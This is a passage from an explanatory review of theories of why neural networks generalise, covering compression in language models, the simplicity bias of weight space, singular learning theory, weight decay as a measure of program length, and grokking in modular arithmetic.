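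Saxe and colleagues soon challenged the claim by showing that the second phase, compression, can result from the type of nonlinearity, the fixed function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. A function that flattens out at both ends sends many different inputs to nearly the same output, so the measured information can fall even if the network hasn't learned to ignore anything. Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks can generalise without the compression phase. The dispute concerned small networks, and for years nobody knew whether language models go through the two phases.

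In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) report that larger networks do compress their data. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through snapshots of OLMo2, a family of open models, saved throughout training. To estimate how much information the internal activity carried, they assigned its directions, by degree, to a set of random reference directions. They then measured how much these assignments depended on the input, meaning the current token or the last few tokens, and how much on the tokens that followed. In the model with 7 billion weights, information about the following text rose first. Then, from about when the loss levelled off, information about the input fell slowly for most of the training run. The model with 32 billion weights followed the same pattern.

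These models approach a simpler limit than the true information bottleneck. A network learns about the following text only through its input, so I(Y;Z) can never exceed I(X;Z). Conklin and colleagues use the line where the two are equal as their bound and acknowledge that the true frontier is generally stricter. Their score is the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which is at most 1. The estimates use at most four tokens of context, because longer sequences recur too rarely in the sample. They therefore do not directly test what a model retains about a whole paragraph or its author. At the longer of these context lengths, the models lost information about the target as well as the input, which does not quite match the original theory's prediction.

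Across 47 open models from six families, the ratio correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. On its own, information about the target had almost no correlation with performance. The strongest predictor, at 0.76, was how much information a model's internal activity contained about which of two answers people preferred. The ratio did not predict how well models follow instructions.

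Conklin and colleagues conclude that language models learn "an optimal compression of the data". This differs from step 2 of the compression argument because it refers to the information in a network's activity and leaves out the length of its weights. Either quantity can be small while the other is large. A program that copies its input to its output fits on one line and discards nothing. A table that assigns each of a million pictures to one of ten categories keeps at most 3.3 bits about any picture, yet it takes millions of bits to write down. The smallest OLMo2 model in the study, with 1 billion weights, has the shortest weight file but the worst score on the paper's measure of compression. After the first phase, it fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

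One mathematical result links the two kinds of compression. The original bottleneck measure treats the map from input to internal activity as fixed, although training shapes that map to fit the data. A network can therefore memorise its training set and still appear to have discarded most of its input. Kawaguchi and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term for how much the map depends on the training data. Yang and colleagues prove that this term can be no larger than the average description length of the weights. A short description therefore guarantees a small correction, but the reverse need not hold.

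## Does the space of possible weights favour simple functions?

The loss does not measure the length of the model, so any bias towards short descriptions must come from elsewhere. One possible source, present before training begins, is the number of weight settings that produce each behaviour, which is vastly larger for some behaviours than for others. If simple behaviours have the most settings, a search that starts from random weights will usually find a simple solution before a complicated one.

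### Counting the settings

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes this idea with the parameter-function map, which links each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. The map is many-to-one, since swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Picking the weights at random, as engineers do before training, produces each function f with some probability P(f). This probability is the share of the weight space that f occupies, often called the function's volume.

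Information theory limits how much volume a complicated function can have. Suppose a short program can calculate P. A sender and receiver who both have that program can agree on a code that uses about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. The function therefore has a description of that length plus the length of the program, and its Kolmogorov complexity K(f) can be no greater. Turned around, this says that P(f) is at most 2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor. Since no algorithm can compute K, researchers replace it with a measure they can compute and fit the constants a and b to their data:

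P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The inequality only sets an upper bound on a function's volume, so it rules out a large volume for complicated functions, but a simple function can still have a small one.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied the bound on Boolean functions of seven inputs. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a function gives a 0 or a 1 for each, so it can be written as a string of 128 bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. For K they used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to gzip's compression method and gives low values to strings with many repeated patterns.

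To see what the bound implies, set a = 1 and b = 0 and suppose that every function reaches its ceiling. A function with a complexity of 20 bits then has a probability of about one in a million, and a function with a complexity of 120 bits is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times less likely. But complicated functions are far more numerous. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K, so together they have a probability of about

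2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

With a = 1 the two effects cancel, and a random network is as likely to compute a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 120. With a = 1/2, any particular function of complexity 20 is 2⁵⁰ times likelier than any particular function of complexity 120. But the functions of complexity 120 are collectively 2⁵⁰ times likelier than those of complexity 20, so a random network will almost certainly compute something complicated despite the large bias towards individual simple functions.

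### Weakening the bias on purpose

Earlier researchers had found that random networks favour simple functions, but they had no good way to change this bias, so they could not show that it was why trained networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues found that they could change it in networks that use tanh, an S-shaped activation function, by varying the spread of the initial weights. When the spread is small, these networks are in an ordered regime, where similar inputs give similar outputs. A large spread puts them in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

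The team sampled 100 million random settings of a network with ten layers of 40 neurons. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as in the case a = 1. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but complicated functions outnumbered them by so much that nearly all the random networks computed complicated ones.

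They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, the networks from the ordered regime made far fewer test errors than those from the chaotic regime. The ordered networks typically settled on a function simpler than the target, and the chaotic networks on a more complicated one. Both did badly on very complicated targets.

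These results followed almost entirely from the random networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For a function with 10% errors and 64 examples, the probability is about one in 850. The team calculated this probability for the most accurate functions at each level of complexity and combined it with the total volume at that level. The resulting prediction closely matched the complexities of the functions that a variant of SGD had found. A wider spread of initial weights also led to worse generalisation in larger networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, but these networks were too big for the full calculation.

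A PAC-Bayes bound links the volume to the error on new data. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with random weights labels all m training examples correctly. Ignoring small corrections, the error rate is at most about ln(1/P(S))/m. If one random network in 2²⁰ fits 64 labels, the bound is 13.9/64, or about 22%. The architecture also compresses labels better when random networks fit them more often, because a sender who predicts the labels by averaging over all random networks needs log₂(1/P(S)) bits. In this example, that is 20 bits instead of 64. The variational code of Blier and Ollivier approximates this exact Bayesian code.

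However, K in these experiments measures the complexity of the function's output table, and a long program can produce a simple table. The ten-layer network has roughly 15,000 weights, which take up 240,000 bits at 16 bits each, while the table of any function it computes fits in 128 bits. A random network that outputs 0 for every input uses all those random weights to compute one of the simplest possible functions. The Lempel-Ziv measure can also be high for a table that a short program could produce. It is high for the first 128 binary digits of π, for example, because they have few repeated patterns.

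The volume of weights that compute a function f gives a description length for f. If a sender and receiver share a long list of random networks, the sender can identify f by the position of the first network that computes it. This takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, where P(f) is the probability that a random network computes f. But this length depends on the architecture used to generate the list, and it can differ greatly from the length of the shortest program that computes f.

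The parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s among the inputs is odd, takes one line of code but is among the most complex functions for one simplified kind of neural network. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) analyses this kind of network, which corresponds exactly to formulas built by joining "and" clauses with "or". Random networks of this kind exponentially favour functions with short formulas, and functions that need long ones are not learnable. With seven inputs, the shortest such formula for parity has 64 clauses, the most that any function needs.

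### Does gradient descent follow the volume?

Everything so far concerns randomly chosen weights, but step 2 of the compression argument is about gradient descent, which could in principle favour functions that random weights rarely produce. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compares the two directly. Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks from different random starts to tell odd from even on 10,000 MNIST digits, stopping each when it made no training errors. They recorded how each network labelled 100 test digits. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible ways to label these digits. The team treated each as a different function and counted how often SGD arrived at it.

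For the comparison, they estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same labels. Finding such weights by trial would have taken far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers. The two sets of probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability in both. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The agreement also held, with some scatter, for other training algorithms, for image networks with a more specialised design and for a network that classified film reviews.

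The number of possible labellings makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. The same study found that errors on different test images were almost independent, so the probability of any labelling follows approximately from the error rates on 100 individual images. SGD and random sampling agreed on which images were hard, which is informative but much less than agreement on 10³⁰ separate quantities. The tests also covered only two-class tasks, and with 50 to 100 test examples they could not distinguish functions that agree on those examples but differ on other inputs.

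The Gaussian process is also limited because it describes infinitely wide networks, in which the features (the patterns that the inner layers detect) do not change during training. Mingard's thesis reports that SGD approximates Bayesian sampling in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn new features. This matters for language models because the Boolean-function study itself suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to the initial one.

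### Guess and check

A more direct test, called guess and check, does not use gradient descent. It draws random weights until a network fits all the training data, then measures how well that network does on new data. If the network does as well as one trained by gradient descent, the volume of good solutions is enough to explain why networks generalise. Chiang and colleagues named this explanation the volume hypothesis in 2022.

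Theory gives this idea some support. Suppose that a random network computes the true rule with probability p. On average, guess and check stops after at most 1/p guesses, so it effectively chooses among about 1/p candidates. By a standard result of learning theory, the number of examples it needs grows with log(1/p), however many weights the network has. If p is 2⁻³⁰, roughly 240 examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) similarly proves that, with enough data, solutions that fit the training set but generalise badly fill only a small part of the volume. The result is useful only if the true rule has an appreciable volume to begin with, as it does when the target network is small ("narrow").

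Experiments have given conflicting results. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that Chiang and colleagues found guess and check comparable to gradient descent, but only on very simple tasks. In 2024 Peleg and Hein found that guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent, and attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss. In 2026 Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes with a method from molecular physics, and found that in many cases most of the volume contained networks that generalised at least as well as those trained with SGD.

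Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these experiments used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had at most 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed rises steeply with each further example, while Yang and colleagues had many more. To study the range between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time, to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm steers the walk into rare regions by lowering its chance of returning to accuracies it has already visited often, and the rarity of each region can be calculated from the size of these corrections. The longest runs took almost four weeks.

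The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for the smallest of their three networks, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the accuracy of a typical weight setting that fits all the training data.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
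| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

With more training images, the advantage of gradient descent falls from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The gap narrowed in most of their comparisons, but for the deeper network on MNIST it widened between 300 and 600 images.

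The conclusion depends partly on how one measures the gap. On MNIST, the typical random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grows. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Nobody knows what happens with the amounts of data that real networks use, since the method is already hard to use with 600 images.

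In at least one setting, gradient descent provably generalises better than guess and check. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which a model fills in a table of numbers by multiplying smaller tables together. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as these models get wider. Pakman and colleagues saw the opposite in their image classifiers, where a typical random solution was usually more accurate in the wider network. The volume of weight space that simple functions occupy is therefore a source of bias, but its strength varies with the architecture, and gradient descent adds a bias of its own.

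### Flat regions and the learning coefficient

The link between volume and description length long predates these experiments. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat minimum, a large region of weight space in which every setting gives a similarly low loss. Weights in a flat region can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits. If a weight between −1 and 1 can vary by 0.1 in either direction without much increase in the loss, it can be specified as one of ten values, which takes 3.3 bits. If it can vary by only 0.001, it must be specified as one of 1,000 values, which takes about 10 bits. The KL term in the variational code and in PAC-Bayes bounds rewards flatness for the same reason.

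Flatness in the ordinary sense is a poor guide to the function a network computes, though. Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the function unchanged but makes the loss change more steeply in some directions. Studies often find that flatter minima generalise better, but whether flatness is the cause is disputed.

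Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume in a way that does not depend on such rescaling. It measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as the limit on their loss tightens. For small ε, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. For a single weight w whose excess loss is w², keeping the loss within 0.0001 of the minimum means keeping w within 0.01 of zero. This range shrinks as the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, w only has to stay within 0.1 of zero, and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

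The theory's main formula concerns the Bayesian free energy, which is the code length of the data when one predicts by averaging over all the weights. For n examples, the part of this code length that comes from one region of weights is approximately

nL + λ log₂ n

where L is the lowest loss in the region, in bits per example. In well-behaved models with k parameters, λ equals k/2, which gives the rule of (k/2) log₂ N bits from the coin example. Neural networks have many redundant directions, so their λ is smaller than half the number of weights, often by a wide margin.

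In this formula, the trade-off between loss and λ depends on the amount of data. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 bits per example and a λ of 100, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 300. The second region saves 0.01 bits per example but needs an extra 200 log₂ n bits, so it gives the shorter code only once n exceeds about 370,000.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses λ to predict how coarsely one can round the weights. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the number of bits needed per weight is about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of weights. The team tested this on open language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights of training snapshots to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated λ, and the linear fit accounted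 for 98% of the variation in the snapshots it covered. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings, so the agreement is a useful check on both measurements.

In these models λ rose as training went on, and later snapshots tolerated less rounding. By this measure, the model's description gets longer during training. This is consistent with the free-energy formula, in which more data can justify a more complex solution, but not with the idea of training as a steady search for smaller programs.

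Some specialists also warn against treating λ as the length of a program. Their counterexample is a computer that occasionally misreads a symbol of its own program. Each symbol the program uses adds at most 1/2 to λ, or at most 1/(s + 2) if the program still gives the right answer after up to s misreadings of that symbol. If these contributions add up, a program of 100 symbols that each contribute the full 1/2 has a λ of 50. A program of 140 symbols that tolerates one misreading of each symbol has a λ of at most 47, so the theory favours it even though it is 40% longer. The volume of a solution therefore reflects robustness to errors as well as brevity, and nobody yet has a full account of what else it reflects.

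This warning is about Bayesian averaging over the weights. It is consistent with the theorem that λ gives the excess length of a two-part code a sender could construct, because that code is itself built around volume. Neither the warning nor the theorem shows which weights gradient descent will reach.

### Simple for which architecture?

If the bias comes from the weight space, changing the architecture should change which functions count as simple. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function. Most of the networks in this line of work use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Teney and colleagues instead learned a new activation function for each task, using two nested training loops. The inner loop repeatedly trained fresh networks with the current function, and the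 outer loop adjusted the function to improve the networks' accuracy on data held back from training. The researchers measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between data points.

On image classification, the new activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth variant that engineers already used. On other tasks the new activation functions helped a great deal, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. These networks closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. One activation function shared across 22 small algorithmic tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

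One of these tasks was modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Networks learned it about ten times faster with the new activation function, a wave similar to a sine. Modular addition has a very short program, but its output jumps back to zero whenever the sum passes the limit. ReLU networks favour functions that vary slowly, and this smoothness often coincides with a short description in photographs but not in arithmetic.

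These results support the claim that the architecture produces much of the bias, since Teney and colleagues changed the bias without changing the type of training. They also weaken the case for step 2, because gradient descent favours different functions with different activation functions, so it cannot favour the shortest program in every case. The initial weights have less influence in ReLU networks than in tanh networks. In the Boolean-function study, widening the spread of the initial weights barely changed the bias in a ReLU network.

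### Shortcuts and the amount of data

A simple function that fits the training data can be the wrong one. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. During training, either half was enough to give the answer. The ReLU networks learned to use only the digit, the simpler of the two, and when the digit no longer matched the answer, their accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing. Networks with an activation function designed for the photographs relied more on the photographs, but with enough training they returned to relying mainly on the digit.

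Such a rule is called a shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust simple solutions to hard problems. Vision took evolution millions of years and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial rule that appears to solve a visual task probably relies on an accidental pattern in the data. The paper proposes using a small network to detect shortcuts, since what it can learn is likely to be superficial. This is a practical objection to the idea that the shortest description generalises best, because the shortest description of a data set uses any accidental pattern that saves bits, and such patterns may not hold in other data.

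*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses two-part codes to show how the choice between a shortcut and a better feature depends on the amount of data. Suppose a model that uses colour takes 100 bits to describe and 0.8 bits to encode each label, while one that uses shape takes 2,000 bits and 0.3 bits per label. For N examples, the totals are 100 + 0.8N and 2,000 + 0.3N bits. The colour model gives the shorter total until N reaches 3,800, after which the shape model does.

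The team tested this on handwritten digits that a network had to sort into small and large. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some added noise, while its colour was a simpler but less reliable clue. As the account predicts, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In a second version, each picture also carried one of many small watermarks, which showed which group of pictures it came from and so helped to predict its label. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise them all. Networks used shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but with more they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on pictures from a new source. When there were more distinct watermarks, the networks needed more data before they switched.

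The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. The networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, whereas an ideal compressor would switch at once. The team estimated each model's description length from its prequential code, using networks trained on data in which only one feature was informative, so "simple" here means quick for that kind of network to learn. The experiment is good evidence that networks trade ease of learning against accuracy as a two-part code would, but it does not show that they come close to the shortest program.

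Language models train on trillions of tokens, enough that even a very complicated feature can shorten the description of the data by as much as its own length. On this account, the bias towards simplicity would have little effect on which features the finished model uses, except where two features predict the text almost equally well.

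## Does weight decay push networks towards short programs?

Weight decay is a more direct candidate than volume, because it puts a price on the model itself. Under plain gradient descent, training with weight decay amounts to minimising

loss on the data + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. A two-part code has the same shape, with L(D|H) in place of the loss and L(H) in place of the penalty. If the sum of squared weights measured the length of the shortest program for the network's behaviour, ordinary training would aim at the shortest total description. For one kind of network, a recent theorem comes close to proving that it does measure this.

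### Turning networks into programs and programs into networks

Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers. An ordinary transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers once for each token it produces. A looped transformer runs the same layers again and again until it produces a stop signal, and its workspace grows as it runs, so it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Its weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a whole multiple of some smallest step δ. Let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights among all such networks, of any size, that compute a function f. Musat proves that

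N(f) ≈ δ² × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Other ways of measuring the size of the weights give the same result, apart from the power of δ. The cheapest networks consist almost entirely of zeros and weights of size δ, so all these measures simply count the non-zero weights.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. To describe a network with W non-zero weights, one can list them, grouped by the neuron they feed. Each entry records the neuron the connection comes from and the value of the weight. Neurons with no incoming weights do nothing and can be removed, so about log₂ W bits are enough to identify any that remain. The list takes about W log₂ W bits, and combining it with a fixed program that simulates looped transformers gives a program for f. Since no program for f can be shorter than K(f), W must be at least about K(f)/log₂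 K(f).

The other half turns a program of n bits into a network with only about n/log₂ n non-zero weights. Musat stores the bits in the pattern of zeros, because giving each bit its own weight, positive for 1 and negative for 0, would use too many weights by a factor of log₂ n. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 possible connections, there are about 2¹⁴⁶⁸ ways to choose 100 to switch on, all with the same strength. The choice can therefore represent 1,468 bits, or nearly 15 per non-zero weight. Zeros add nothing to the norm, so a large, mostly empty grid can store many bits while keeping the norm small.

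A small circuit then reads the grid one cell at a time, using one counter for the row and another for the column. The rest of the network, whose size does not depend on the program, simulates a universal computer that decodes the bits and runs the program.

Musat also applies the result to training data. With the right λ, the function that minimises the loss plus the penalty gives a two-part code whose length approaches the shortest possible as tasks become more complex. The right λ depends on the logarithm of that shortest length, so a rough estimate of the length would be enough to choose λ. For looped transformers, this proves a version of step 2 of the compression argument, but for the global minimum of the training objective rather than the network that gradient descent reaches.

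### How far the theorem is from real training

That substitution is the theorem's most important limit, and Musat acknowledges that the results do not cover the training process. Such a minimum would probably be hard to reach, because the construction in the proof stores a program in an arbitrary pattern of connections. This raises the same problem Sutskever described, that one small edit can make a program do something completely different.

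The precision of the weights also matters. With unlimited precision, the digits of a single weight between 0 and 1 could encode a whole library, and the weight's size would not indicate how much it stored. Real networks have limited precision, but the smallest non-zero number in a common 16-bit format is below one ten-millionth, so a weight of 0.01 adds as much to the sum of squares as about 28 billion weights of that smallest size. The norm of an ordinary network therefore mainly reflects how large its weights are, and hardly at all how many are non-zero. Weight decay even favours two weights of 0.005 over one of 0.01, which works against sparse networks.

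The formula also becomes accurate very slowly as programs get longer. Musat's construction needs about n/(log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n) non-zero weights to store n bits. For a program of a million bits this is 375,000 weights, while the theorem's formula gives 50,000. At a trillion bits the construction still needs about twice as many weights as the formula gives, though a different construction might need fewer at these sizes.

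Musat also doubts that ordinary priors over weights match Solomonoff's universal prior. In an earlier version of the paper, Musat concluded that they match up to a logarithmic factor, but the November 2026 version gives partial results against this. Suppose one draws every weight independently from the same distribution and keeps enlarging the network. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every network is too sparse to produce any output. A sensible prior over programs has to give short, working programs a definite share of the probability, and neither case obviously does.

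One counterargument is that a large transformer could use a few layers to simulate a universal computer and the rest to store a program. Random weights would then favour short programs, because a short program leaves more of the weights free to take any value. Musat leaves open whether this holds when the number of non-zero weights is unlimited. The volume experiments of Mingard and colleagues were more encouraging for networks without loops.

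### Circuits instead of programs

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies ResNets, which are networks without loops in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before. The paper links a weight norm of these networks to the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates the network's function. Unlike program length, this number grows with the amount of computation. A two-line program can repeat a step a million times, but the corresponding circuit may need millions of gates.

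Jacot's norm multiplies the size of each weight by a measure of how strongly it can affect the output. When this norm is small, most of the connections can be deleted with little effect, and the rest can be converted into a small circuit. A small circuit can also be converted into a ResNet with a small norm if the function it computes is fairly smooth. But converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so if the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the norm guarantees only a circuit of about a million.

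The result is weaker than Musat's, but it may be more useful for explaining training. It concerns functions so hard to approximate that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Among these, the functions with small circuits form an almost convex set, so a mixture of two of them also has a fairly small circuit. In a convex problem, a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Jacot hopes to use this to prove that gradient descent finds an approximately smallest circuit, but has not done so. The norm in the theorem is awkward to minimise by gradient descent, and weight decay shrinks a different one. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* replaces the norm with a training objective designed to measure description length.

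### Grokking and addition on a circle

These theorems describe ideal solutions. To see what weight decay does during actual training, researchers have often studied grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers that learned arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network computes.

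Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 60 and 70 make 17. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly learned all the training pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Its middle layers combine the values for a and b using the identities

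cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

and so obtain the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so 130 and 17 come out the same. The output layer then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 for a reliable choice. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores much lower at others.

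Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, apparently because the other frequencies had contributed only noise.

Because they knew the algorithm, they could also follow how it developed. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. The rotation algorithm then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Over the next few thousand passes the network removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. The sum of squared weights fell slowly while the algorithm formed and sharply while the memorised answers were being removed.

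*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Both can fit the training data, but the generalising circuit produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) explains why this takes so long, using a toy model with two weights, x and y, and the loss (y − x²)². The loss is zero everywhere on the curve y = x². Near the curve, gradient descent on this loss moves the weights almost straight towards it. Once they reach it, weight decay is almost the only force left, and because it is weak, it moves them slowly along the curve towards the smallest norm, at x = y = 0.

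This process shrinks the norm a little at a time by moving between nearby solutions that fit the data, so on a more complicated surface it could stop at a solution whose norm is much larger than the minimum.

### Measuring the network as it groks

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured the description length of networks during training. They rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations, as far as possible without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount. They then compressed the result with bzip2, a file compressor. In small transformers that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Without weight decay or another regulariser, the size stayed high and the networks never generalised. *Grokking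 as Compression* (2023) reports a similar fall on three other tasks, using a different measure of complexity.

The result depends on removing noise from the weights first. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the raw weights, the compressed size barely changed during training, because random digits left over from the start of training took up most of the file. Rounding alone did not reveal the rise and fall in networks that learned addition or subtraction with weight decay.

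These experiments support the idea that generalising networks have shorter descriptions, but they also show that weight decay doesn't minimise those descriptions. Small weights can still store information in their finer digits. DeMoss and colleagues therefore trained networks with noise added to the weights, which makes the finer digits useless, and with a penalty that favours simpler weight matrices. These networks also solved the tasks, and they compressed to a smaller size than networks trained with weight decay alone. Gradient descent could therefore reach shorter solutions in the same architecture than it had found with weight decay alone.

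### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another regulariser, and many researchers once thought regularisation was essential. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further by scaling up all its output scores, which doesn't change its answers. The scores grow until the wrong answers' terms in the softmax sum are lost to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the correct answer's term is more than about eight million times larger than the rest combined. The loss then rounds to exactly zero, much of the gradient disappears, and learning stops.

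Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, with a version that grows more slowly and avoids these errors. Networks trained this way grokked addition modulo 113 without weight decay, while their weight norm increased substantially. The output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, much as in Nanda and colleagues' network, though Prieto's team called this check very superficial. In another experiment, they kept the ordinary softmax and removed the part of each gradient step that only rescales the weights. These networks generalised almost immediately. On this account, weight decay helps mainly because it stops the scores from growing out of control.

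Some explanations based on small weights are compatible with the growing norm. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than 1 scales up the scores without changing which answer scores highest, so the total norm is a poor measure of complexity. A better measure is the norm needed for the correct answer to outscore the others by a fixed margin. Lyu and Li showed in 2020 that, for a broad class of networks, gradient descent without weight decay tends to reduce this relative norm even while the total norm grows. A bias towards small weights may therefore come from gradient descent itself.

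*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that grokking can happen without weight decay in a simple model. Each example has one weak feature that always gives the correct label and hundreds of random features unrelated to the label. The model quickly fits the training labels using accidental patterns in the random features. It learns the weak feature much more slowly, especially when the signal is weaker, and accuracy on new examples rises only then. The proof assumes fewer random features than training examples. Too much weight decay stops the model from ever relying enough on the weak feature. In this model, the weak signal causes the delay, without any search for a shorter description.

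Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small networks on modular addition and found that grokking always began at nearly the same weight norm for a given task and strength of weight decay. They then repeated the training but rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm fixed at a level within 15% of that value. The networks still grokked, but a 10% larger norm roughly doubled the time they took. A small norm therefore speeds up generalisation but is not necessary for it. The effect changed when they added layer normalisation, a standard component of language models that rescales a network's internal activity and so makes the overall size of the weights less important.

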